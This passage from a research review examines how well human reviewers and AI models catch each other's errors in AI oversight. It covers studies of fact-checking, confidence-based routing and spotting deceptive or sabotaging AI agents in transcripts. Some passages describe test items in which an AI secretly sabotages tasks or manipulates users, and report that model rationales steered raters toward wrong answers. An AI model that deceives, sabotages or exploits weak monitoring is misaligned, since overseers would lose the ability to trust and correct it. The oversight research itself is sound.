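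These figures overstate how often one student and one model would agree on a wrong answer, because many students who answer wrongly do not choose the most popular wrong option. In an illustration in the same paper, 30% of students choose one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third. If that were typical, a student and the largest model would give the same answer to roughly 39% of the questions they both got wrong and would visibly disagree on the other 61%.

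More capable models may give wrong answers that are more human-like. For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace, because Sally's king brings the first possibility to mind. This doesn't follow, because Sally could also have a king if the second possibility were true.

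In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested 38 models on 383 problems, which they generated from a theory that predicts the fallacies people commit. Models rated higher on a public leaderboard did not answer more of these problems correctly, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted fallacies (a rank correlation of 0.36). The researchers designed every problem to invite a fallacy, and they compared the models' answers with the theory's predictions rather than with people's answers to the same problems.

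*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) uses real human answers to puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which are not multiple choice. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the least common one, which turns red. The most frequent wrong answer fits a different rule, in which the rightmost shape turns red, and this rule works for the first two examples but not the third.

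To recover such rules automatically, LeGris and colleagues gave a language model a wrong answer and a computer program that solves the puzzle correctly. They asked it to change up to eight lines so that the program would produce the wrong answer. They ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched that answer, allowing a difference of up to two cells in larger grids. After setting aside probable slips such as stray clicks, they recovered at least one rule for 49% of people's wrong answers. The figure was between 52% and 63% for the two AI models they studied, one of which they tested at three levels of reasoning effort.

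Both people and models oversimplified. The method can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the researchers also applied it to correct answers for comparison. On puzzles with hand-written solutions, the programs behind people's errors were 19% shorter than the correct program, while those behind correct answers were 5% shorter. The programs behind the models' errors were shorter than their comparison programs by 12% for the most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, and by 29% for the least accurate, GPT-OSS-120B at low effort.

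People and models also both settled for rules that fit only some of the examples. Such rules accounted for about 21% of people's recovered errors and 20% to 40% of the models'. The most common error for both was to apply the right operation but let the wrong feature control it, as in the puzzle with the rightmost shape.

LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors using counts of the operations each program had gained or lost. They scored each classifier by how often it would rate a random human error as more likely to be human than a random model error, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were between 0.65 and 0.69 for all the models together. They ranged from 0.68 to 0.77 for models less accurate than people, but only from 0.57 to 0.63 for models more accurate than people, which was not reliably better than guessing.

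The better models' errors were thus harder to tell from people's, which fits the trend Richardson and colleagues found. This can be true even if strong models stop sharing people's difficulties, as the other finding suggests. A stronger model may fail on fewer of the questions that people fail on, while its remaining wrong answers look more like human ones.

The evidence from the puzzles is limited. Counting operations describes a program crudely, and the comparison covers only 56 puzzles that people and every model sometimes failed. The method also found no rule for about half of the human errors, and these may be the errors least like a model's.

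People and models did not usually have trouble with the same puzzles. Over 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and each model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, lower than the correlation between any two of the models. A person who solved each puzzle independently would therefore often be right where a model was wrong. A reviewer who only checks the model's answer may not do as well. For example, if the model followed the rule "turn the rightmost shape red" and that rule fits the first two examples, a reviewer who tests it only on those two will think the answer is correct.

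## Combining independent human and model answers

When a person and a model answer separately and a fixed rule combines their answers, the model cannot influence the person's answer, so any gain must come from the answers and how well the rule weights them.

### Pairs of people, pairs of classifiers and mixed pairs

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tried this with 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as oven, bear and bicycle. They distorted each photograph with four levels of noise, making 4,800 images. Each of 145 people classified 200 of these images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, all long obsolete now, sorted the same images.

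The merging rule is Bayesian, which means that it finds the category that most probably led to the two answers. Steyvers and colleagues assumed that each judge forms a hidden score for every category, usually highest for the correct one. They used pictures with known answers to estimate how good each judge is, how each expresses confidence, and how strongly the two judges' scores rise and fall together. They then used these estimates to calculate the most probable category for a new picture. If the person hesitantly answers "cat" and the classifier confidently answers "bear", the merged answer will usually be "bear".

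The correlation between the hidden scores, ρ, was about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. (It differs from φ because it takes in how sure the judges are as well as whether they are right.) To see why this matters, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the abilities of the two judges, meaning how far the correct category's score stands above the others on average, in units of noise. According to the formula that Steyvers and colleagues derived, the best possible merging is as accurate as a single judge with ability

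$$s_{\text{pair}}=\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2-2\rho s_1s_2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

If every judge is right on 80% of the pictures, and the correlations are the ones Steyvers and colleagues used for their own predictions, the formula gives these accuracies.

| | Correlation ρ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | – | 80% |
| Two classifiers | 0.71 | 85% |
| Two people | 0.62 | 86% |
| A person and a classifier | 0.33 | 91% |

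Each of the three pairs has two votes. A second vote of the same kind adds five or six points here, and a second vote with less similar errors adds about five more than that.

### How far apart the two accuracies can be

Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity as a mixed pair beating both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers, which requires the person and the classifier to be fairly close in accuracy. With the same correlations, a person who is right on 80% of the pictures needs a classifier that is right on roughly 63% to 96%. Below that range, the person would do better with a second person, and above it, the classifier would do better with a second classifier. If the person's and the classifier's scores were uncorrelated, the range would extend from about 35% to nearly 100%. Steyvers and colleagues tested the prediction in 320 comparisons with different noise levels and classifiers,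 and mixed pairs did best only when the two accuracies were similar.

Although the classifiers are outdated, the bound applies to any two judges whose scores roughly fit the formula's assumptions. Only the correlations have to be measured again for each new model.

At the upper limit, a second classifier would add as much as the person, but the person would still help. With the classifier at 96%, the classifier and the person together would be right on almost 98% of the pictures if the rule weighed their answers perfectly. In practice people reveal far less than their full scores, so some of that gain would be lost.

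### Knowing who is sure

Such rules rely heavily on confidence. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, the combined answers for the noisiest pictures were right 74.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the people's confidence and to 70.1% without the classifiers' confidence. It fell to 63.6% when the rule used only the answers, with no information about confidence or about which categories each judge tended to mix up.

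Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a simpler rule. It multiplies each judge's vote by the judge's confidence and by a weight learned from past cases, then adds up the results. They applied it to a test in which 171 neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models from Meta had to say which of two versions of a research abstract reported the real findings. The models were more accurate than the neuroscientists, yet adding one neuroscientist improved every team of one, two or three models. Without confidence, the improvement was no longer reliable. (On the noisy pictures, the simpler rule did just as well without it.)

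Yáñez and colleagues left out the strongest models of the time because they expected people to add little when paired with a much better model. Their result therefore shows that a less accurate person *can* help, under conditions chosen to make this likely.

How well a judge's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones can matter more than its accuracy. Li and Steyvers (2025) worked out when this happens in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Suppose a person is right 75% of the time, regardless of the model's confidence. Model A is also right 75% of the time, and a random right answer from it has higher confidence than a random wrong one 92% of the time. Model B is right 80% of the time, but its right answer has the higher confidence in only 64% of such pairs. Following whichever judge is more likely to be right on each case gives 88%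 accuracy with model A and 81% with model B.

Li and Steyvers tested their formula on 4,000 pairs made from the people and classifiers in the picture experiment, and its predictions correlated at 0.92 with the pairs' actual accuracy. The roles can also be reversed, so a reviewer who knows when to trust their own judgement may be worth more than a slightly more accurate one who is equally confident in every answer.

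### Doctors and language models

Naming a disease is far harder than picking one of 16 categories. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) used 2,133 written cases from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. About 3,700 doctors, more than half of them still in training, had submitted 40,762 answers, each a single diagnosis or a ranked list. Five language models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed five diagnoses for every case.

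A program first matched every answer to a standard medical vocabulary, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as the same diagnosis. Each diagnosis then got one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for whoever had made the list. Doctors and models got more weight for being right on past cases, especially when the others had been wrong. Each model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one, because many had answered only a few cases. The diagnosis with the most points came first in the merged list.

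A single doctor's answer included the correct diagnosis in 51% of cases, and the merged list of five doctors included it in 78%. Individual models included it in 46% to 66% of cases. Merging one doctor's answer with one model's gave better results than either alone for every model, though the best model gained the least. Adding a single doctor's answer even improved the merged list of all five models, which by itself had outperformed 85% of the doctors.

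The models left out the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. In 30% to 38% of those cases, a single doctor named it. These figures and the doctors' accuracy give an approximate four-cell table, in which "right" means that the list contains the correct diagnosis.

| Percentage of cases | Model with the fewest misses | Model with the most misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41 | 31 |
| Only the doctor right (opportunity) | 10 | 20 |
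| Only the model right (risk) | 25 | 15 |
| Both wrong (joint error) | 24 | 34 |

If the errors were independent, the doctor would have named the correct diagnosis in 51% of the cases each model missed. The actual shares correspond to a φ of about 0.3 for both models, close to the values for the safety tasks and mixed tasks in the first section. Doctors and models shared many errors, but doctors could still have corrected many of the models' mistakes.

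The comparison is somewhat unfair to the doctors because the models always made five guesses, while a doctor could stop after one. Some of the doctors' misses may only reflect shorter lists. Zöller and colleagues also note that the platform's editors choose cases for their teaching value and may leave out many routine ones. They consider the improvement an upper limit on what to expect in a clinic.

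### Different errors or just more votes?

A group of reasonably good judges tends to improve when it gains any new member, so testing whether a mixed group gains more than that requires keeping group size constant. Zöller and colleagues compared a group of doctors with an equally large group in which a model replaced one doctor. The mixed group was more accurate when it included the best or second-best model.

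This rules out the number of votes as the explanation, but it doesn't show that different errors are responsible. Both of those models were more accurate than the average doctor, so the group might have improved only because a stronger member replaced a weaker one. Replacing a doctor with an equally accurate model would show whether different errors improve the group's answers.

The wrong answers provide more direct evidence. When two models both put a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one more often than a doctor and a model did. This matters a great deal for a rule that adds up points, because a mistake shared by two judges gets points from both. Wrong answers that differ spread their points widely, since the medical vocabulary lists more than 83,000 disorders, while correct answers add theirs to the same diagnosis.

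The doctors' errors probably contributed something that another model's would not have, but these data don't show how much. The picture experiment provides clearer evidence because it compared pairs of equal size across a wide range of accuracies. In that experiment, both an additional vote and less similar errors helped.

### When the model is clearly better

The newest results are less encouraging. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule that needs neither confidence ratings nor a track record. A person and a model answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. The rule overturns the model only when two people independently disagree with it.

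If all errors are independent, and a person is right with probability $p$ and the model with probability $m$, this rule beats the model alone when

$$m < \frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is the probability that two people who give the same answer are right. If each person is right 70% of the time, it is 84.5%. Two such reviewers could therefore improve on a model that is considerably more accurate than either of them.

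Berger and colleagues tested the rule on six existing sets of human and model answers, covering skin cancer, faked videos, political forecasts and whether defendants would be arrested again. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and took 28% to 44% less human work, but it was less accurate than the model alone on all six sets. This was true even for the rearrest predictions, where the model was only slightly better than a single person and the rule would have been worthwhile if errors had been independent. People shared errors with one another and with the model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the formula assumes.

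Merging also failed with stronger language models. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had people and nearly twenty models predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, while fundraising was still under way. The ranking by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated 0.74 with the final ranking. The best of three trained investors reached 0.45, and the combined choices of 346 managers reached 0.19. No mixture of human and model predictions beat the best model.

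That is a harsh standard, because nobody knew in advance which model would be best, and with 30 projects its lead may be partly luck. Still, the gap is wide, and a rule that gives much weight to forecasts barely better than chance will usually make the combined forecast less accurate.

In medicine, the gap between models and doctors has grown since Zöller and colleagues' data, which compared doctors with GPT-4. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports results for about 150 primary care cases. On a 100-point scale for the choice of diagnostic tests, Claude Opus averaged 90.3 and physicians 66.9. Opus was rated poor or very poor in 4.7% of cases, compared with 20.7% for physicians. The study did not combine their answers, but doing so could fix at most the 4.7% of cases, about seven, in which Opus was rated poor or very poor, even if the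 physicians did well on all of them.

Some cases where human review seems to add value may also reflect errors in the answer key. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), senior physicians made fresh diagnoses for the 20 hospital cases on which ten models and expert panels had disagreed most. Nine of the ten models matched these new diagnoses better than the panels did. The 20 cases were picked for disagreement, so we can't use them to estimate how often panels are wrong in general, but they suggest that assuming the expert is right whenever a model disagrees can make human review look more useful than it is.

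### Testing whether people know something extra

The forecasters in the Kickstarter study read the same summaries as the models, but in other settings many reviewers know things that the model does not, such as what a patient said on the way in. Reviewers with low accuracy may still have valuable information but use it poorly.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for such information and applies it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided which patients to admit to hospital, and their decisions were compared with a standard risk score based on nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The doctors were right on 55% of patients, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right on 79%. But the doctors were being cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who needed hospital care, while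 the score rule would have admitted only 73%.

To test whether the doctors knew anything beyond the nine facts, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine. In a pair where the doctors admitted only one patient and only one turned out to need hospital care, they would have been as likely to admit the wrong patient as the right one if they relied on the nine facts alone. Swapping the two decisions would then reduce errors as often as it increased them.

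Among 1,000 identical pairs, the decisions and the outcomes both differed in 44. Swapping the decisions would have added errors in 42 of these and removed errors in only 2. The doctors evidently knew something relevant beyond the nine facts. It may have been whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out. No algorithm that uses only the nine facts could replace that knowledge.

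The same test works for a particular model if one pairs cases by the model's output instead of by the facts it received. For a language model, one could pair cases where it gave the same answer with the same confidence, then check whether the reviewers' answers still predict which of the two it got wrong. This version is probably more practical, because two long documents are almost never identical.

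A positive result shows that useful information exists, but not how much it could improve a merging rule's accuracy. In the hospital data, that information made a visible difference in only 44 of 1,000 pairs. The test also assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome, which is doubtful where admission leads to treatment. Alur and colleagues argue that this was a minor problem in their data, because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on urgent treatment.

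### Training a model to hand over cases

*Learning to defer* is a way of training a model to decide which cases to hand to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Earlier systems passed on any case where their confidence was low, as if the person were equally reliable on everything. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is poor at spotting a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the diagnosis itself, despite its low confidence.

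Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a simple way to train such a model. They add one extra option, "defer", to the list of possible answers. Every training case comes with the correct answer $y$ and the answer a person gave. If $g_y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer and $g_\perp$ the probability that it assigns to deferring, training minimises

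$$-\log g_y \;-\; [\text{person right}]\,\log g_\perp,$$

where the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards the model for answering correctly. The second rewards it for deferring, but only on cases the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a model that minimises this loss perfectly will defer exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best guess, which is the ideal routing rule from the section on probability theory.

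Training both skills together can also make the model's errors more different from the person's. Suppose the person is right 95% of the time on one kind of case, which makes up 60% of the total, and is much weaker on the rest. A small model trained on its own might reach 80% accuracy on both kinds. If the person handled the first kind and the model handled the rest, overall accuracy would be 89%. A model trained with this division in place can specialise in the second kind, and if it reaches 90% there, overall accuracy rises to 93%. The benefit is greatest when the model is too limited to learn everything, so a large language model may gain less from specialising.

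*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews later work that extends the method to numerical predictions and to several experts with different strengths. All of this work depends on records of how people did on similar cases. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling many people's records, since people's decisions tend to follow common patterns. But a model trained this way learns when a typical reviewer is right, and the reviewer on duty may be right on different cases.

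## Experiments on tasks taken from AI oversight

Human oversight of AI is more like checking a chatbot's facts, or judging whether an AI agent reported honestly on its own work, than naming the object in a photograph. In three studies, people and models did such oversight tasks on the same items. The studies are not independent, because Rishub Jain helped lead all three, first at Google DeepMind and later at Sampura Research. Members of the team left DeepMind to start Sampura, a nonprofit, as they explain in *Sampura Research Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment*.

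### Checking a chatbot's facts

Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from replies that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The sentences were like this one, from a reply about why some lakes are green: "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as correct.

The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now long out of date, that the researchers had trained for the task. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They took the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs with that verdict as its confidence.

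This model was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Majority votes of ordinary online workers, who could also search the web, were right on 80.6%. The routing rule used the workers' vote whenever the model's confidence was 62% or lower. On the 280 sentences where this happened, the workers' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts than the model reached alone.

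The rule worked because people's accuracy fell less than the model's on the sentences that were hard for the model. With only two possible verdicts, a model whose runs split almost evenly does little better than chance, while a person can still look the claim up. Human and model errors on these sentences were also only weakly correlated (φ of about 0.1). In a later round, individual unassisted raters were right on 71.3% of the low-confidence sentences that the model got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong.

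The researchers chose the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which somewhat inflates the result. But a range of other cut-offs also beat the model alone, and so did the 62% cut-off with a new round of ratings.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues also tested whether the model could help people with these hard sentences, even though it did worse on them than people did. They gave nine groups of raters different parts of the model's output and left a tenth group unassisted.

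Raters who saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences the model got right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. On the sentences the model got wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted raters. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and overall accuracy did not improve reliably. Offering a bonus for accuracy did not reduce this overreliance on the model.

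Showing raters the model's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict, raised their overall accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%. No other form of assistance raised it reliably. Accuracy rose to 79.3% where the model was right and was 64.0% where it was wrong, slightly above the 61.5% that unassisted raters achieved on the same questions. One plausible reason is that a model can draw the wrong conclusion from good quotations, while a person who sees only the quotations may draw the right one. Another group saw two opposing cases, as in a debate, and did no better than unassisted raters. They had about twice as much text to read as any other group, so they may have ignored it.

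In a follow-up, the majority vote of raters who saw the search results and quotations was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Using these votes in the routing rule brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, two percentage points higher than with unassisted raters.

Practice probably accounts for part of those two points, because people from the earlier rounds could participate again. When the researchers later compared assisted and unassisted raters from this more experienced pool, routing reached 90.3% with unassisted votes and 90.5% with evidence-assisted ones. Showing these raters everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, lowered their individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. So evidence helped newcomers, but reviewers who check facts regularly may not need it.

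### A broader set of tasks and a smaller gain

Xu and colleagues tested whether the result held outside fact-checking. They collected 1,886 items from nine sources, including questions about long stories, graduate-level science, logic puzzles and facts that take a web search to find. Three sources were transcripts of AI assistants at work, and the rater had to say whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence each time. They then dropped one source of simple factual questions because the model was right on 98.3% of the test items from that source.

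The 420 raters were online workers who had experience evaluating AI models but weren't experts in the subjects. They could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on AI alone. This makes the test realistic, but it may also have made some of their errors more like the model's.

On the 952 test items, the people's majority votes were right 49.9% of the time and the model was right 68.9% of the time. The opportunity, as given in the first section, was 8.9% (85 items). The best routing rule was right 69.3% of the time, 0.4 percentage points more than the model alone.

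The rule got 660 items right, and the model alone got 656. Three of the four extra items were web lookups. The fourth was from the science test, where the correct answer was always the first option because the interface had kept the order of the source data. People chose the first option 38% of the time on that test and 21% of the time on the other multiple-choice tests, so the layout may have helped the rule get this item right. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain of 0.4 points. A standard significance test gives a false positive about 5% of the time when there is no effect, so the study could hardly have distinguished this gain from zero.

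On 122 test items where GPT-5-mini had little confidence, the model was right 37.7% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 35.2% of the time. These items were just as hard for people as for the model, so there was little to gain by handing them over. In the earlier fact-checking study, by contrast, people were almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the model on its low-confidence sentences.

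### How much the errors overlap

Shi and colleagues looked for tasks with more room for improvement. They reviewed more than forty existing tests related to AI safety and kept those on which a screening model was right less than 70% of the time and the answer key seemed reliable. This left 3,957 items from eight tests. The tasks included judging whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Others tested cultural knowledge, reasoning, web research and fairness.

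The participants were 416 online workers. At least three people judged each item without assistance, and at least three others judged it with each of two kinds of assistance. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For unassisted people and Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7%, the risk was 15.5% and the oracle accuracy was 78.0%, as reported in the first section.

We can see how far the errors overlap by comparing each opportunity with its expected value if the errors were independent, which is the people's accuracy multiplied by the model's error rate.

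| | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| Model's error rate | 31.1% | 34.7% |
| Opportunity if errors were independent | 15.5% | 21.7% |
| Actual opportunity | 8.9% | 12.7% |
| Actual opportunity as a share of the independent one | 58% | 59% |

In both studies, people could make just under 60% of the corrections that would have been possible if human and model errors were independent. More corrections were possible in the later study because the people were more accurate and the model was slightly less accurate, not because their errors differed more.

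The rise from 8.9% to 12.7% therefore mostly reflects how the researchers chose their tasks, rather than a trend. Xu and colleagues looked for tests on which AI clearly outperforms laypeople, which keeps the opportunity low. Shi and colleagues rejected tests on which models already did well, which keeps it high. On one rejected test, which involved finding hidden backdoors in computer code, the screening model was right on 95.8% of the sample, so even a perfect reviewer could have corrected only about 4% of the answers. Neither 8.9% nor 12.7% is a good estimate of how often an overseer at work would have something to correct.

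Some of the overlap comes from mixing easy and hard tests. In the study by Xu and colleagues, calculating the independent opportunity separately for each test and adding up the results lowers it from 15.5% to 12.0%. About half of the missing corrections are therefore explained by some tests being harder for both the people and the model. In the study by Shi and colleagues, the same calculation on the 3,163 test items lowers the figure only from about 21% to about 20%, while the actual opportunity was 12%. Most of the overlap in that study came from the people and Sonnet failing on the same items within a test.

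Lucky guesses can also inflate the opportunity, as they may have done with the rotated objects. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the opportunity was largest on 64 transcripts of AI agents doing office work, some of which involved secret sabotage. People were right on 14 of the 27 transcripts that the model got wrong, but someone tossing a coin would get about 13 or 14 of those right, and people were right on only 42% of the 64 transcripts overall. The answer key is also doubtful, because it counts a transcript as deceptive only if the secret task succeeded, so a judge who noticed a failed attempt is marked wrong.

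### Why confidence finds so few of the corrections

Xu and colleagues worked out the model's average confidence in each cell of the four-cell table.

| | GPT-5-mini's average confidence |
|---|---|
| Both right | 0.81 |
| Only the model right | 0.77 |
| Only the people right | 0.65 |
| Both wrong | 0.52 |

The model was least confident on the items that the people also got wrong. Sending people the least confident items first therefore mostly gives them errors they share with the model and can't correct. The researchers' rule sent people only 9 of the 85 items where they would have corrected the model. Since the net gain was four items, the rule must also have replaced five correct answers with wrong ones. Even a cut-off chosen using the answer key would have gained only 0.6 points.

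Madras and colleagues saw this weakness in routing by the model's confidence alone, which does not account for how reliable the person is. The weakness did no harm in the fact-checking study because people stayed fairly accurate on the sentences that were hard for the model.

Sometimes a model's confidence doesn't indicate where it is wrong. On the transcripts of possibly suspicious assistants, a random correct answer from GPT-5-mini had higher confidence than a random wrong one only about half the time, as would happen by chance. None of the 39 confidence measures tested did appreciably better. These transcripts made up 19% of the test items but 33% of the opportunity, so confidence failed where people could help most, or where they most often guessed right.

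Shi and colleagues found the same problem on household tasks. In 39 cases where people correctly refused an unsafe instruction, Sonnet accepted it in all five of its runs. A rule that measures confidence by how often the model's runs agree gives these cases full confidence and keeps the model's answer.

The experiments covered 260 combinations of test, model, confidence measure and type of assistance, with several routing rules for most of them. Even the best rule for each combination, picked after seeing the test results, had an average accuracy 0.3 points below that of the better of the two sources.

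That comparison is strict because the "better source" could be the people on one test and the model on another. Following whichever was more confident, Sonnet or the unassisted people, gave 67.9% across all test items, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone. This gain is probably real, but it is less than a tenth of the 12 points that always choosing correctly between them would have added.

On the household tasks, people were right 84.7% of the time, Sonnet 78.3%, and the rule based on confidence 79.3%, so letting people judge all of these tasks would have been better than using the rule to choose which ones to give them. Shi and colleagues also had a language model read each question and route it according to the human strengths that Xu and colleagues had observed, such as spotting social manipulation. Accuracy averaged about a point below that of the model alone, a difference that could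 easily be due to chance. The router helped on deceptive messages but did harm on cultural questions, which suggests that people's strengths in one set of tasks poorly predicted their strengths in the next.

The researchers also tested several methods that read the internal activations of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, but none consistently beat the better source.

### Where people corrected the models

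People corrected Sonnet most clearly on household tasks with explicit instructions. They correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only one that people accepted. Using people's answers instead of Sonnet's would have prevented a net 46 unsafe actions and added a net 14 needless refusals. This would be an improvement unless a needless refusal is more than three times as bad as an unsafe action.

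People had a smaller advantage over Gemini than over Sonnet. They caught 20 unsafe tasks that Gemini accepted and missed 8 that it refused. Neither had a clear advantage on safe tasks. So part of the apparent human strength on these tasks is a weakness of Sonnet's.

People were less suspicious than the models on the trading agent's reports, so they aren't more suspicious on every task. As the first section showed, whenever people corrected Sonnet, it had raised a false alarm. Gemini showed the same tendency. When it and people disagreed about honest reports, people were right 21 times and Gemini 3 times. On the deceptive reports, both models caught four that people missed, and people caught none that either model missed. A human check would have reduced false alarms here without catching any more deception.

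The cultural questions each listed several possible answers, and the judge had to mark each as true or false. When Sonnet marked more than one as true, people were right in 96 of the disagreements and Sonnet in 23. When Sonnet marked exactly one as true, people were right in 20 and Sonnet in 133. Giving people the questions where Sonnet marked more than one answer as true would have corrected 73 more errors than it introduced, raising accuracy on this test by about six points. The best rule based on confidence raised it by 1.5 points.

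This rule was devised with hindsight, and it may have little to do with cultural knowledge. Exactly one answer was true in 93% of the questions. People who are used to multiple-choice tests may have assumed this and picked the single best answer. If so, a one-line instruction to the model might have corrected many of the same errors.

In the study by Xu and colleagues, when people corrected GPT-5-mini on web lookups, the question always took a single search, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better when a question required several facts in sequence. The raters' lack of expertise limited what they could correct on the harder subjects. They were right on only 44% of the graduate-level science questions, and a chemist or physicist might have corrected many more errors. The results apply more to lay reviewers, whom developers can hire in large numbers,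 than to specialists.

### How assistance reduced the corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet produced up to three candidate answers with a short rationale for each, and raters saw them in random order without Sonnet's ranking or confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The table shows how often the majority of raters was right.

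| | When the model was wrong | When the model was right | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 76.3% | 62.5% |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 20.6% | 83.6% | 61.7% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 77.8% | 62.5% |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 21.8% | 89.3% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the opportunity shrank from 12.7% of items to about 7% with Sonnet's candidate answers, and from 13.2% to about 8% with Gemini's subtasks.

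When the model's first choice was wrong and another candidate was correct, people rarely chose the correct one, although the list was meant to help them notice such errors. Among those who picked a listed answer, only 11% picked the correct one on the deception test and 16% on the test of users' preferences. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so the rationales probably persuaded them to pick the wrong one. A model that favours a wrong answer is likely to write a strong argument for it and describe the correct one as a remote possibility.

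The subtasks were meant to direct people's effort to the parts where the model's confidence was low, but it rarely was. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left the rater nothing to fill in.

In one item, a user worried that writing for streaming audiences had damaged the art, and raters had to say which of two replies the user preferred. All three unassisted raters chose correctly. Gemini split the question into subtasks, including which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and answered both with the reply the user had not preferred. This made a single opinion look like several separate findings. In one subtask, Gemini noted that the two replies shared the same stock text, which might have counted against the reply it favoured, but all three assisted raters still chose that reply.

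The subtasks can also leave out the original question altogether. In the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini broke down a conversation about gardening in which a tutor was secretly manipulating the user. It produced ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. This method gave the wrong answer on all 17 deception items tested. For the later study, the researchers had the model state the overall goal and explain how each subtask served it.

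Assistance doesn't always lower people's accuracy on the model's errors. When Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers on its low-confidence items, individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% where the model was right and from 19.3% to 24.6% where it was wrong. The second increase could easily be due to chance. However, accuracy on the model's errors had little room to fall, because without assistance these raters already got about four in five of those items wrong.

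The drops in accuracy in the study by Shi and colleagues may not be entirely due to the assistance. The researchers did not assign raters to conditions at random, and different people took part in each condition of a test. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgements of the 640 household tasks, so if they were unusually careful, they could have made assistance look worse than it was. The assistants also worked without web search, while the models whose errors define the table's columns could search on the factual and cultural tests. On the web-research questions, candidate answers lowered people's accuracy by 26 points, probably partly because the assistant couldn't look anything up and gave poor advice. The lack of search can't explain the result on unsafe household tasks with detailed plans, where people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.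 The fact-checking study, which compared separate groups of raters at the same time, also found that showing people the model's verdict and reasoning made them less accurate on the cases the model got wrong.

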